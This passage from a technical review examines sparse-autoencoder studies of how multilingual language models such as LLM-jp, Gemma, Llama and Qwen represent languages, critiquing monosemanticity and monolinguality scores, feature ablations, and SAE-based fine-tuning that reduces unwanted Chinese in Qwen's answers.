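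The researchers then read the texts for the first 100 features at each checkpoint and sorted those features into four groups. Token-level features activate on only one token, such as "cat". Synonymy features activate on different expressions with the same meaning, such as "cat" and ねこ. Related-meaning features activate on expressions such as "cat" and "dog". The researchers labeled the remaining features uninterpretable.

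At step 100, one feature activated on pieces of an earl's title, on "pollution" and on the Japanese for "Japan's". By step 10,000, there were features for "known", as in "also known as", and for 設備 ("equipment"). In the final model, a single feature activated on descriptions of a substance's colour or smell in both languages. The share of uninterpretable features fell steadily over the six checkpoints. Token-level features increased until the middle of training, and the two groups of conceptual features grew after that. Inaba and colleagues conclude that the model learns tokens before concepts, and that it learns each language separately before it learns the correspondences between them.

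These two conclusions are closely related because Japanese and English have few tokens in common, so a token-level feature nearly always belongs to one language. A model that had learned only to distinguish tokens would therefore appear to separate the languages. Conceptual features confined to one language are better evidence of separate learning. The preprint shows two such features from step 10,000, a Japanese one for a person's birth and upbringing and an English one for proper nouns.

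The proper-noun feature also shows how uncertain the sorting is. Inaba and colleagues put it in the synonymy group, although the airport and the football association that activate it don't mean the same thing, and they acknowledge that sorting by hand is subjective. The sample is also small, so if 50 of the 100 features are token-level, the true share among all 32,768 could plausibly be from 40 to 60 percent.

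*スパースオートエンコーダーを用いた大規模言語モデルのチェックポイント横断分析* (稲葉, 乾 and colleagues, 2025), the Japanese conference version of the preprint, illustrates synonymy with 猫 and ネコ, two spellings of the same Japanese word. A synonymy feature therefore does not have to involve two languages. The conference version also lists automatic sorting as future work, which the November paper carried out in a different form.

### Token entropy, semantic entropy and monosemanticity

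To compute a feature's scores, Inaba and colleagues use only the tokens on which its activation exceeds 70 percent of its maximum on the evaluation text. They classify the feature as English if more than 90 percent of these activations come from English text, as Japanese if more than 90 percent come from Japanese text, and as mixed otherwise.

The cut-off of 7 affects this classification. A feature that reaches a strength of 10 on English text and 6.9 on the Japanese translation would count as English, although it responds to both languages, because all its Japanese activations fall below the cut-off. "English feature" in this paper therefore means a feature that responds most strongly to English.

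To measure meaning, let $f(v\mid i)$ be the share of feature *i*'s kept activations that fall on token *v*. Token entropy, much like the entropy that Heap and colleagues computed, measures how varied these tokens are:

$$H_{\text{token}}(i) = -\sum_{v} f(v\mid i)\,\log f(v\mid i)$$

Semantic entropy measures how varied their meanings are. Inaba and colleagues look up each token's embedding in the 3.7-billion-parameter model and group tokens whose embeddings have a cosine similarity above 0.1. (Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles.) With $p(c\mid i)$ as the share of activations that fall in cluster *c*,

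$$H_{\text{semantic}}(i) = -\sum_{c} p(c\mid i)\,\log p(c\mid i).$$

Monosemanticity is one minus the ratio of the two:

$$R_{\text{mono}}(i) = 1-\frac{H_{\text{semantic}}(i)}{H_{\text{token}}(i)}$$

In the paper's example, 50 percent of a feature's activations fall on "dog", 40 percent on "cat" and 10 percent on "hat". With base-10 logarithms, the token entropy is 0.151 + 0.159 + 0.100, or about 0.41. "Dog" and "cat" form one cluster with a share of 0.9 and "hat" forms another with 0.1, so the semantic entropy is 0.041 + 0.100, or about 0.14. Monosemanticity is 1 − 0.14/0.41, or about 0.66. Changing the logarithm base scales both entropies by the same factor, so the score stays the same.

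The entropy score doesn't require a language model to write or judge a label. It therefore avoids a weakness of label-based scores that Paulo and Belrose (2026) describe in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, where they find it difficult to separate the quality of the label from that of the feature. The entropy score also has weaknesses, which are easiest to see after a little algebra.

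### What the monosemanticity score rewards

Token entropy always equals semantic entropy plus the average entropy inside the clusters. If $H_c$ is the entropy of the tokens within cluster *c*, the score can therefore be written as

$$R_{\text{mono}}(i) = \frac{\sum_c p(c\mid i)\,H_c}{H_{\text{token}}(i)}.$$

So it measures how much of the variety in a feature's tokens lies within clusters of similar meaning. A reader would expect something else from the name, namely how much of the feature's activity falls on its main meaning. The two can come apart badly, as some invented features show alongside the paper's own example:

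| Tokens that activate the feature | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | Monosemanticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" only | 0 | 0 | 1 (by definition) |
| "dog" 99%, "hat" 1% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |
| "dog" 50%, "cat" 40%, "hat" 10% | 0.41 | 0.14 | 0.66 |
| eight animals and eight tools, equally often | 1.20 | 0.30 | 0.75 |

A feature that activates only on "dog" has zero token entropy, so the ratio is undefined, and Inaba and colleagues set the score to 1. If one activation in a hundred falls on an unrelated word, each token is its own cluster, the two entropies are equal and the score drops to 0, although most people would still call this a dog feature. The paper mentions that a feature consistent in both form and meaning can score close to 0. The 70 percent cut-off removes weak stray activations, but a single strong one is enough to cause the drop.

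The last row has the opposite problem. Its feature has two unrelated meanings, yet it scores higher than the feature with 90 percent of its activity on pets, only because each of its meanings is expressed by eight different words. An average over thousands of features may still track their real quality, but a single feature's score is not much use without looking at its tokens.

The clusters depend on token embeddings, which are the same wherever a token occurs, so a feature that activated on every "space", whatever its meaning, would get a perfect monosemanticity score of 1. In *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders Through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues test whether SAE features respond differently to "space" in contexts that give it different meanings. They also report that deeper layers help the model distinguish the senses of a word,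 an effect that a score based on fixed embeddings can't measure.

The embeddings matter even more for bilingual features. A feature that activated equally often on "ritual" and its Japanese equivalent, 儀式, would score 1 if the similarity of the two embeddings were above 0.1 and 0 if it were below. One feature in the final model activates on "ritual", "ceremon" (a piece of "ceremony" or "ceremonial") and 儀式. It scores only 0.62, compared with 0.85 for one that activates on "assign", "assigned" and 割り当て ("assignment"), though both seem equally clear to a reader. The same embeddings are used for all the checkpoints and model sizes, so the measure is consistent across them.

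Two random directions in the 3,072 dimensions of these embeddings have a similarity with a standard deviation of only about 0.018, so a threshold of 0.1 is stricter than it may seem. However, learned embeddings often have a common component that raises all their similarities. Inaba and colleagues justify 0.1 as a balance between grouping related tokens and keeping unrelated ones apart, but they report no results for other values. They also do not specify whether a token must resemble every member of a cluster or just one. If one is enough, chains of similar pairs can join largely unrelated words.

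Features that cover several tokens in a row also tend to score low. For example, a feature for building materials might activate equally on the four tokens "brick", "wood", "-" and "frame". If only "brick" and "wood" fall into the same cluster, the score is 0.25, although the feature has a clear subject. The paper shows a real feature of this kind, active on phrases like "brick and sandstone", with a score of 0.55. However, a feature for Japanese street addresses also covers several tokens at a time and scores 1.00, presumably because numerals and address words have similar embeddings.

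Other definitions of monosemanticity don't use clusters. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, for example, uses a distance between probability distributions to compare how strongly a feature activates on texts about different concepts. This works for a feature of any length, but someone has to choose the concepts first, whereas the entropy score can be computed for all 32,768 features without a list of concepts.

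### From random features to shared ones

The clearest evidence of changes during training comes from layer 14 of the 3.7-billion-parameter model. Up to about 400 million tokens of training, most features there are mixed and have low monosemanticity. Two features from the very start of training activate on scattered words in both languages and score 0.19 and 0.24.

Between 400 million and 4 billion tokens, the mixed share falls sharply and monosemanticity rises. By then, one feature activates on "give", "gave" and "given", and another on the Japanese names of Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom. After 4 billion tokens, the mixed share rises again while monosemanticity stays high, and features appear such as one for both "assign" and 割り当て.

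These stages differ greatly in length. Four billion tokens is about 0.2 percent of the model's 2.1 trillion training tokens, so the "late" stage covers nearly all of training. If the languages are ever separate in this model, they are separate at the very beginning, and the rest of training gradually links them.

One could not infer this history from the mixed share alone. The evaluation text contains equal amounts of English and Japanese, so a feature that activates on random tokens responds to both about equally and counts as mixed. A perfect translation feature also counts as mixed. When few activations survive the cut-off, a random feature can also appear monolingual by chance. With only three left, there is a one-in-four chance that all three come from the same language.

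Inaba and colleagues therefore read the mixed share together with monosemanticity. This is sensible but incomplete, because they plot the two as separate distributions over all features. For example, if 40 percent of features were mixed and the overall average score were 0.7, the monolingual features could average 0.9 and the mixed ones just 0.4. The average score of the mixed features alone would settle whether they tend to be monosemantic. Without it, the case for shared meaning rests on the printed examples and on the injection experiment, in which mixed features have a measurable effect on the model.

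The low scores at the start of training are a useful control. Heap and colleagues found that labels and fuzzing scores often fail to distinguish a trained model from a random one, whereas here the computed score is clearly lower for a model that has learned almost nothing. But some of the difference may come from the SAEs. Inaba and colleagues chose the learning rate for each model size on its final checkpoint, so the SAEs for early checkpoints used a learning rate tuned to a very different model. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, also warn that very early checkpoints are often hard to reconstruct accurately from a few features. Reconstruction errors for each checkpoint would show whether the early SAEs were poor.

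### Following one feature through training

The SAEs for different checkpoints, like the two Arabic SAEs, have no matching entries, so researchers can compare the proportions of different kinds of features but can't tell whether a particular English feature became bilingual. The share of mixed features might have risen because old features expanded into the other language or because new features replaced them.

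Bayazit and colleagues get round this with a crosscoder, a variant of the SAE that learns one dictionary for several checkpoints at once. It adds up contributions from the activation $x_c$ at each checkpoint *c* to get a single set of feature strengths, then rebuilds each activation with a separate decoder:

$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_c W^{c}_{\text{enc}}x_c+b_{\text{enc}}\Big),\qquad \hat{x}_c=W^{c}_{\text{dec}}f+b^{c}_{\text{dec}}$$

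Each feature keeps its number across checkpoints but can have a different direction in each. A feature's effect at a checkpoint is the estimated drop in the model's preference for the correct verb form in a test sentence if the feature were set to zero. To show when the feature matters, the size of this effect at one checkpoint is divided by the total over the checkpoints compared. If the effect is 0.1 at an early checkpoint and 0.3 at a later one, the later checkpoint's share is 0.3/0.4, or 0.75.

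One of their models is the multilingual BLOOM 1B, whose crosscoders they trained on text in ten languages. They compared checkpoints from 550 million to 341 billion tokens and found that more universal features gradually replaced features for particular tokens and languages. This agrees with the LLM-jp result, and comes from a different model, a different method and more languages. However, the finding is qualitative, based on reading the ten most influential features at each checkpoint for one grammatical task, subject-verb agreement.

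*Learning to Read Out* (2026) compares ways to apply SAEs to the unembedding matrix of Pythia-160M across training checkpoints. Separate SAEs reconstruct each checkpoint but need far more active features, and an SAE trained only on the final checkpoint fails on early ones. A dictionary shared across checkpoints avoids both problems but requires many more parameters, because each checkpoint has its own encoder and decoder.

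An alternative to SAEs is to build the TopK function into the language model, as *TopK Language Models* does. This makes the model's own activations sparse and often readable.

### Layers and model sizes

Up to 4 billion tokens, all layers of the 3.7-billion-parameter model develop in much the same way: the mixed share falls and monosemanticity rises. After that they diverge. The slides by Inaba and colleagues summarise the fully trained models as follows:

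| Part of the model | Mixed share | Monosemanticity | Their interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7B, lower layers | high | low | many polysemantic features |
| 3.7B, middle layers | medium | high | many bilingual features |
| 3.7B, upper layers | low | medium | many features that depend on context |
| Small models, middle layers | low | medium | almost no bilingual features |
| Large models, middle layers | medium | high | many bilingual features |

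The lower layers have the most features that mix Japanese and English, but the words they mix are not translations of each other. One feature in layer 2 activates on the English word "on" and on 南極 ("Antarctica"), and scores 0.22. Inaba and colleagues suggest that layers near the input must distinguish about 100,000 different tokens, more than the 32,768 features available. If they are right, the mixing is an artifact of the SAE, and a larger dictionary would reduce it. The Italian study weakly supports this. Its dictionary was twice as large, and layer 2 had many more features tied to a single token than the deeper layers did.

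In the upper layers, features cover longer runs of tokens as training proceeds. Inaba and colleagues attribute the lower monosemanticity to this, which is plausible because their score penalises features that cover long runs. However, a feature that activates indiscriminately would also produce long runs, so they don't prove that a feature has a coherent meaning. Distinguishing the two cases would require reading a random sample of upper-layer features, similar to the hand sorting in the preprint.

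The 150-million-parameter model also learns each language separately at first, at least in its middle layers. Its share of mixed features then recovers much less than in the largest model. Its lower layers stay at the stage of mixed features with low monosemanticity, and feature length grows less in its upper layers.

Part of the difference between sizes could again be a measurement artifact. Each SAE has 32,768 features, which is 16 per activation dimension for the 1.8-billion-parameter model but fewer than 11 for the 3.7-billion-parameter model. An SAE with more features per dimension may be more likely to split a shared concept into an English and a Japanese feature, which would make a smaller model look less bilingual. Using the same number of features per dimension for every model would test this.

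### Adding bilingual components to an earlier checkpoint

Scores computed from activations cannot show whether the model uses its mixed features. To test this, Inaba and colleagues added components from the fully trained 3.7-billion-parameter model to an earlier checkpoint. They call this checkpoint a mid-training model, but it had been trained on only about 40 billion tokens, or 2 percent of the eventual total. They chose it because its share of mixed features was still fairly low.

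Both models read the same text. The SAE for the trained model encodes that model's activations at layer 14, and a mask sets every feature to zero except 5,000 of one type: English, Japanese or bilingual (that is, mixed). The decoder turns what remains back into an activation, and a tenth of the result goes into layer 14 of the earlier model:

$$X_{\text{mid}} \leftarrow X_{\text{mid}} + \alpha\, D\big(\text{mask}\odot E(X_{\text{full}})\big),\qquad \alpha = 0.1$$

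*E* and *D* are the SAE's encoder and decoder. The results are averages over five runs. Perplexity measures how uncertain the model is about the next token, so lower is better. COMET-22 is an automatic score for translation quality, and higher is better.

| Features added | English perplexity | Japanese perplexity | Both | COMET-22, English to Japanese | COMET-22, Japanese to English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
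| none | 18.70 | 25.78 | 22.43 | 61.1 | 56.4 |
| English | 18.53 | 25.64 | 22.28 | 61.4 | 56.9 |
| Japanese | 18.65 | 25.33 | 22.17 | 61.3 | 57.2 |
| bilingual | 18.36 | 25.20 | 21.96 | 62.5 | 57.2 |

The bilingual features reduced overall perplexity by 0.47, or about 2 percent. On English text they reduced it twice as much as the English features did, while on Japanese text their advantage over the Japanese features was smaller. They gave the largest gain in translation into Japanese, but in the other direction their gain equaled that of the Japanese features.

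Inaba and colleagues repeated the perplexity test with three values of α and three numbers of features. The baseline figures differ from those in the first test and are inconsistent with each other. The perplexity for both languages combined is lower than for either one, which is impossible if the combined figure pools the two. Still, bilingual features gave the best result of any feature type on each language in all nine settings. With α at 0.2 and only 1,000 features, even these made the overall perplexity very slightly worse.

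It is less clear that the bilingual features performed best because they are bilingual. The comparison used the same number of features of each type, but some types were more active than others. Japanese features are mostly inactive on English text, and English features on Japanese text, while bilingual features can be active on both, which favours them in any score that combines the two languages. Even on a single language, bilingual features may activate more often or more strongly than the others, and so add a larger vector. A fair comparison would scale the added vectors to the same length.

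The English features, oddly, helped almost as much with Japanese text as with English, lowering perplexity by 0.14 on Japanese and 0.17 on English. They may activate on Japanese text, but too weakly to reach the cut-off used to classify them. Another possible cause is the constant offset that the decoder adds to every reconstruction. Under the formula, a tenth of that offset enters the earlier model on every token, even when the mask has removed all the active features. Running the experiment with every feature masked would show how much of each gain comes from the offset.

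## Monolinguality scores and Chinese features in Gemma and Qwen

Inaba and colleagues sorted LLM-jp's features by the language of the text that activated them most strongly. In *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025) instead ranked features by how much more active each one is in a given language than in nine others. They then removed the top-ranked features to see whether the model depended on them. The Qwen team at Alibaba, which includes several of the same researchers, later used the ranking to reduce unwanted Chinese in its models' answers.

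### A score for monolinguality

Deng and colleagues used SAEs that other groups had published: Gemma Scope for Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and Llama Scope for Llama 3.1 8B. These are English-first models. Only about 3 percent of Llama 3's training data was multilingual. The test text came from Flores-200, a collection of English sentences translated into 200 languages. They ran the first 100 sentences through each model in English, Spanish, French, Portuguese, Japanese, Korean, Thai, Vietnamese, Chinese and Arabic. For a feature *s* and a language *L*, the score is

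$$\mu_s^L=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}_L|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{D}_L} f_s(x),\qquad \gamma_s^L=\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{I\neq L}\mu_s^I,\qquad \nu_s^L=\mu_s^L-\gamma_s^L$$

Here $f_s(x)$ is the feature's strength on activation *x*, $\mathcal{D}_L$ is the set of activations from text in language *L*, and *K* is the number of languages. μ is the feature's average strength in one language, γ is the mean of its averages in the other nine, and the monolinguality score ν is the difference.

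Feature 13788 at layer 10 of Gemma 2 2B has an average strength of 16.51 on Chinese, 4.69 on Japanese, 2.49 on Korean, 1.98 on Thai, 0.52 on Vietnamese and 0.18 on Arabic. It is zero on the four European languages. The averages for the nine languages other than Chinese add up to 9.86, so their mean, γ, is 1.10, and ν for Chinese is 16.51 − 1.10 = 15.41.

The same feature also has a positive score of 2.28 for Japanese. Japanese shares many characters with Chinese, which could explain some of the feature's activity on Japanese text, but modern Korean and Thai hardly use these characters. The feature may respond to something broader than Chinese, with Chinese as the strongest case.

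A feature can score high for more than one language. One with an average activation of 10 on both Spanish and Portuguese and zero elsewhere would score 10 − 10/9, or 8.9, for each. In six layers of Gemma 2 2B, the second-ranked French feature is also among the top two for Spanish. Deng and colleagues also set no minimum score, so every language has "language-specific" features by construction, even if none is very specific.

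Because ν is a difference and not a ratio, it also favours features with large activations. A feature that averages 1.5 on Thai and zero on every other language scores 1.5, far below feature 13788, even though it is more specific to one language. For the same reason, scores from different layers or models aren't comparable. The top scores rise from below 10 in the first layer to several hundred in the last in Gemma 2 2B, and from about 0.1 to about 30 in Llama 3.1 8B.

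### What parallel text controls for

If the Chinese sample were about cooking and the French one about football, a cooking feature would look specific to Chinese. Parallel text removes most of this problem because it contains the same sentences translated into each language. It can't remove differences in script, so a feature for Thai letters and a feature for the Thai language would get similar scores.

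Token counts also affect the score, because μ is an average over tokens. A feature that activates once per sentence, equally strongly in every language, gets a positive score for the language whose sentences take the fewest tokens.

Style is harder to equalise. The English sentences in Flores are originals and the rest are translations, so a feature for translated prose could look like a feature for every language but English. Flores also covers only some kinds of writing, so a feature for classical Chinese would probably score low on it even if it fired only on Chinese text.

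Deng and colleagues plotted the top four features for each language alongside an arbitrary one, feature 2000, for comparison. Feature 2000 scores close to zero, while the top feature usually scores well above the second. The gap between first and second is informative, but the comparison with feature 2000 is weak, because the best of many thousands of features will beat one picked at random even if the languages differ only by chance. A stricter test would score the chosen features on sentences not used to choose them.

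### The language of the word or of its context

A high score could come from a feature that merely recognises the words or letters of one language. To test this, Deng and colleagues mixed languages within a sentence, which linguists call code-switching. They had GPT-4o write five simple sentences in each language, all ending in a noun, and replaced the noun with its equivalent in eight other languages. One English sentence about a museum visit, for example, ends in "gallery", *galería* or 画廊. They then measured how strongly the language features activated on the noun, with and without the words before it.

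The Spanish feature activates weakly on a French or Korean noun alone. It activates more strongly when the noun follows a Spanish sentence, though still less than on a Spanish noun, and the feature for the noun's own language weakens. Both changes are larger in deeper layers, and larger for French nouns than for Korean ones. The same patterns appear with Japanese and Thai sentences and in all three models.

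The features therefore depend on context as well as on the word. A feature that detected only the alphabet would respond equally in both conditions, since the letters of the Korean noun are the same. Deng and colleagues suggest that the model processes the foreign noun as if it were Spanish. The features may instead represent the language of the next word. A language model uses its activations at each token to predict what follows, and a Spanish sentence will most likely continue in Spanish whatever its last noun. This would also explain why context matters more in deeper layers, which are closer to the prediction.

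### Removing one feature or two

To find out whether the model uses these features, Deng and colleagues removed their directions from the residual stream and measured how much worse the model predicted text in each language. They used directional ablation, which subtracts the part of the activation *x* that lies along a feature's direction:

$$x' = x-\hat{d}\,\hat{d}^{\top}x$$

where $\hat{d}$ is the direction scaled to length 1. This is not quite the same as setting the feature to zero. Suppose the activation is (2, 0), produced entirely by a feature with direction (1, 0). Ablating the direction (0.6, 0.8) of a second, inactive feature subtracts 1.2 × (0.6, 0.8) and leaves (1.28, −0.96). The activation changes although the ablated feature wasn't active, because the two directions overlap. An advantage of the method is that it never replaces the activation with the SAE's reconstruction, so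 reconstruction error can't affect the result.

Ablating the top two features for a language raised the loss on that language much more than on the others, and the size of the increase varied greatly from layer to layer. Deng and colleagues show these increases only in charts. The axis for French features in Gemma 2 2B runs from 0 to 8. If they measured loss with natural logarithms, as is usual, an increase of 1 multiplies perplexity by about 2.7. Ablating the French features had almost no effect on Japanese in any layer, but it raised the loss on Spanish in some layers, which Deng and colleagues attribute to a feature that ranks in the top two for both French and Spanish.

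The small effect on other languages partly results from how the features were chosen. A feature that barely activates on Japanese text contributes little to the activations there, so removing it changes little. This selection did not guarantee the rise in loss on French, which is the more important finding. A useful control would be to remove an equally large component from the activations on French text, along the direction of an unrelated active feature.

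Deng and colleagues also compared removing the first French feature, the second, and both. In some layers, removing both hurt performance on French by more than the sum of the two separate effects. On Spanish and Japanese, the joint effect was about equal to that sum. They conclude that the features of one language work in synergy.

Prediction loss can produce this pattern even if the features contribute independently. Suppose the right word leads its only rival by 4 logits, and each of the two French features adds 3 logits to that lead. The loss is log(1 + e⁻⁴), or 0.02. Removing one feature cuts the lead to 1 and raises the loss by 0.30. Removing both leaves the right word 2 logits behind and raises the loss by 2.11, more than three times the sum of the separate effects, even though the effects on the logits are additive. Small effects, like those on Japanese, stay close to additive in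 the loss too. Measuring logits as well as loss would show whether the features interact.

Activation statistics alone show that a direction is active on French text. The ablations also show that the model relies on this direction to predict French. But they don't show what the ablation changed in the model, because a model that has lost its knowledge of French and one that continues the text in fluent English would both have a high loss on French text.

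### Qwen-Scope and its training text

*Qwen-Scope* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the Qwen team's set of SAEs for seven of its Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models. The SAEs cover the residual stream at every layer. They use TopK with 50 or 100 active features per token, and most have 16 times as many features as the activation has dimensions. Six of the seven are base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions.

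The training text was a sample of the company's in-house pretraining data, and Alibaba Cloud puts the sample at half a billion tokens. Neither source gives the shares of Chinese, English and other languages, so outsiders can't tell whether a Thai feature is missing because the model lacks it or because the sample had too little Thai. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) offers SAEs trained on the public FineWeb-Edu collection for the instruction-tuned Qwen3 models. Their training is easier to reproduce, but FineWeb-Edu consists of English web pages, which makes it less suitable for studying Chinese.

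### The Chinese feature behind unwanted switches

Qwen models occasionally insert Chinese into answers that should be in another language. In one case, an English prompt produced a partly Chinese response. The Qwen team ranked the features by how strongly they activated on this response and found a highly active Chinese feature, number 6159. When they suppressed it during generation, the model answered entirely in English. This is a single example chosen by the developer, so it doesn't show how often the fix would work.

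The team also averaged the Chinese feature's pre-activation, its value before the SAE sets weak features to zero, over the tokens leading up to the first unwanted Chinese token. It rose gradually and peaked at the switch in all five models they examined, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 families. They then subtracted a multiple of the feature's direction at the token just before the switch. Larger multiples led to fewer switches, while subtracting an English feature made almost no difference.

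They made this edit at the final layer, where a feature's direction acts almost directly on the next token's logits. The experiment therefore shows that the feature promotes Chinese tokens, but not where in the model the switch began. The gradual rise beforehand is a better clue to the cause, though it could also reflect a context that was making Chinese more likely for other reasons.

### Training the model to keep the feature quiet

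Suppressing a feature at every step of generation is inconvenient, so the Qwen team built the correction into fine-tuning. Their method, SASFT, picks Chinese features by the monolinguality score and adds a penalty to the usual training loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reduce}}=\mathbb{E}_{j\neq L}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}_j}\Big[\sum_{s\in S_L}\mathrm{ReLU}\big(f_s(x)-\alpha_j\big)\Big]$$

In this formula, $S_L$ is the set of features for the unwanted language *L*, *j* is the language of the training text, and $f_s(x)$ is now the pre-activation. The constant $\alpha_j$ is the feature's usual pre-activation in language *j*. If the Chinese feature normally has a pre-activation of −2 on English text and a token raises it to −0.5, the penalty is 1.5, even though the feature still counts as inactive. The penalty therefore applies before any Chinese appears.

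They measured success by the code-switching ratio, the percentage of responses that contain any text in the unwanted language, so a response with one stray character counts the same as one with a whole paragraph. *SASFT* (2025), the earlier paper on the method, notes that existing tools can't reliably detect switches as small as a single character. The three unwanted languages tested, Chinese, Russian and Korean, are much easier to spot in English text than French would be, because they don't use the Latin alphabet.

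The table gives the developer's own results for the larger of two fine-tuning datasets. The main baseline is ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. Of the other two baselines, one adds GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, and the other adds a penalty that does not use SAE features.

| Model | Unwanted language | Ordinary fine-tuning | With GRPO | With other penalty | With SASFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
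| Qwen3-1.7B | Chinese | 0.81% | 0.66% | 0.53% | 0.22% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Russian | 0.19% | 0.11% | 0.09% | 0.03% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Korean | 0.36% | 0.34% | 0.06% | 0.00% |
| Qwen3-8B | Chinese | 0.96% | 0.70% | 0.70% | 0.66% |
| Qwen3-8B | Russian | 0.16% | 0.09% | 0.12% | 0.07% |
| Qwen3-8B | Korean | 0.43% | 0.22% | 0.23% | 0.07% |

*Qwen-Scope* claims a reduction of more than half in most settings. For the two Qwen models, this holds for ten of the twelve combinations of model, language and dataset. Both exceptions are Chinese in the 8-billion-parameter model, where the ratio fell by 31 percent with the larger dataset and 26 percent with the smaller one. Chinese was the most common unwanted language, so the method helped least with the larger model's most frequent problem. It was also barely better than the alternatives there. The ratios of 0.66 and 0.70 percent would be 66 and 70 switches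 in 10,000 responses, a difference that could easily be chance.

The Qwen team says the method maintains or slightly improves general ability, but their benchmark scores for the smaller dataset are more mixed. The 1.7-billion-parameter model lost about 2 points on MGSM, a multilingual mathematics test. The 8-billion-parameter model lost 2 points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and almost 3 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, but gained 2.4 on the programming test HumanEval. The baselines' scores changed by similar or larger amounts, so these differences may be mostly noise.

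### At which layers the model settles on a language

A model's output depends on both the content and the language it predicts, and prediction loss mixes the two. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, separated them with activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of a model into another. They looked for sentences that a model translates well in one direction, such as Hindi to English, and badly in another, such as Kashmiri to Chinese. One layer at a time, they copied the activation at the last token of the good translation's prompt, a colon after the name of the target language, into the same position in the bad translation's prompt.

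If copying an activation changes the output to English, the activation must have carried information about the language. To check whether it also carried the sentence's content, the experiments repeated the copying with an activation from a different sentence and with an average over many sentences. They used 22 pairs of translation directions and nine language pairs from a reading test.

In Gemma 3 4B, copying before layer 15 did almost nothing. Between layers 15 and 16, the output switched to English, and an activation from the wrong sentence worked as well as one from the right sentence. Across the pairs with English as the good target, 68 to 94 percent of outputs ended up in English. Content began to transfer at layer 17. In the reading test, accuracy rose from 22 percent at layer 16 to 71 percent at layer 17 with the right passage's activation, but stayed near chance with the wrong one.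 Other target languages mostly emerged around layers 22 to 24. Qian and Scherrer found the same order in three models:

| | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen3.5 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of layers | 34 | 32 | 32 |
| Switch to English | 16 | 18 | 13 |
| Content begins to transfer | 17 | 19 | 14 |
| Specific target language emerges | 24 | 28 | 24 |
| SAE reconstruction fidelity | 0.90–0.96 | 0.45–0.73 | 0.26–0.55 |

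They describe the early English signal as a default. A separate test on Gemma, without any patching, supports this. When the model translates from English into Norwegian Nynorsk, its next-token prediction read out at layer 22 gives English function words a probability of 0.47, which falls to 0.03 near the last layer. When it translates into Chinese, the probability of Chinese characters starts to rise only at layer 24. A feature that promotes Chinese at the final layer, like the one the Qwen team ablated, therefore acts after the model has largely settled on its output language.

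The layer boundaries are approximate because Llama switches to English gradually over several layers. Patching also shows where information at one token can change the output, but not where the model computed that information. Other tokens may carry some of the same information.

### Which language signals the features capture

Qian and Scherrer then tried to reproduce the switch to English with SAE features. For each layer, they chose three to seven features whose strongest examples matched the languages involved. They removed the features for the original target language, added the features for English, or did both. Copying the full activation put 76 to 97 percent of Gemma's outputs into English. The feature edits left this share at its usual 0 to 5 percent, even at four times the normal strength.

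A regression on feature directions suggests why. It measured how well the 50 most relevant features could together rebuild the average difference between the good and bad prompts. These features captured 80 percent of the difference's squared length at layer 13 but only 48 percent at layer 15, where the switch begins. Doubling the number of features raised the layer 15 figure to 54 percent. The English default thus behaves like a single direction in the model, but no small set of dictionary features describes it well.

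Closely related languages gave the reverse result. Fifty features at layers 24 and 25 captured 91 to 95 percent of the difference between Nynorsk and Swedish or between Ukrainian and Russian, but editing them didn't change the output language. Even when the whole activation was copied, only 6 to 7 percent of outputs switched language, compared with 0 to 3 percent normally. The features may represent the distinction correctly while the output language depends on other tokens.

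These failures don't contradict the ablations by Deng and colleagues, which tested whether the model needs a direction, not whether adding English features is enough to change the language. Qian and Scherrer also intervened only once, at the last token of the prompt, whereas Deng and colleagues measured loss over whole texts.

The SAE features were more useful for separating language from content. Qian and Scherrer divided the features active in Gemma's good translations into those that appeared in at least 90 percent of sentences and those that appeared in only a few. Removing the second group from the copied activation improved the result at layer 16, where only the switch to English mattered, but worsened it from layer 17 on, which independently confirms that content becomes important there.

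Poor reconstruction limits the conclusions we can draw from the other two models' features. Fidelity here is one minus the length of the error divided by the length of the activation, a harsher scale than the usual squared error. A fidelity of 0.45 means the squared error is 0.55², or 30 percent of the activation's squared length, while 0.90 means 1 percent. Editing Qwen-Scope features also failed to switch Qwen to English, but the missing information could have been in the part the SAE didn't reconstruct. On Llama, Qian and Scherrer found no feature exclusive to one language and didn't attempt the switch.

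Deng and colleagues did report language features in the same Llama model. They used a smaller Llama Scope dictionary, averaged feature activations over all the tokens of ordinary sentences, and accepted the top-ranked features without requiring them to be exclusive. Qian and Scherrer looked only at the colon that ends a translation prompt. The text before and after that colon is often in different languages, so a feature that reliably activates on running Chinese text may not be active there when the model is about to write Chinese.

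## Scoring feature explanations in fifteen languages

The monolinguality score helps find features that are strong in one language, but it doesn't show what those features respond to within that language. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025) added labels that describe this. They selected features by how often each one fires in fifteen languages, then had one language model label each selected feature and another test the labels. They also broke the label scores down by language, so we can ask whether the usual scoring pipeline works equally well on all of them.

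### From firing rates to entropy

Their method, SAE-LAPE, adapts a measure that other researchers designed for neurons, language activation probability entropy (LAPE). For each feature, let $p^k$ be the share of tokens in language *k*'s text on which the feature is active. Dividing these rates by their sum turns them into a probability distribution over the languages, and the entropy of that distribution measures how widely the feature's activity is spread:

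$$p'^k=\frac{p^k}{\sum_m p^m},\qquad \mathrm{LAPE}=-\sum_k p'^k\ln p'^k$$

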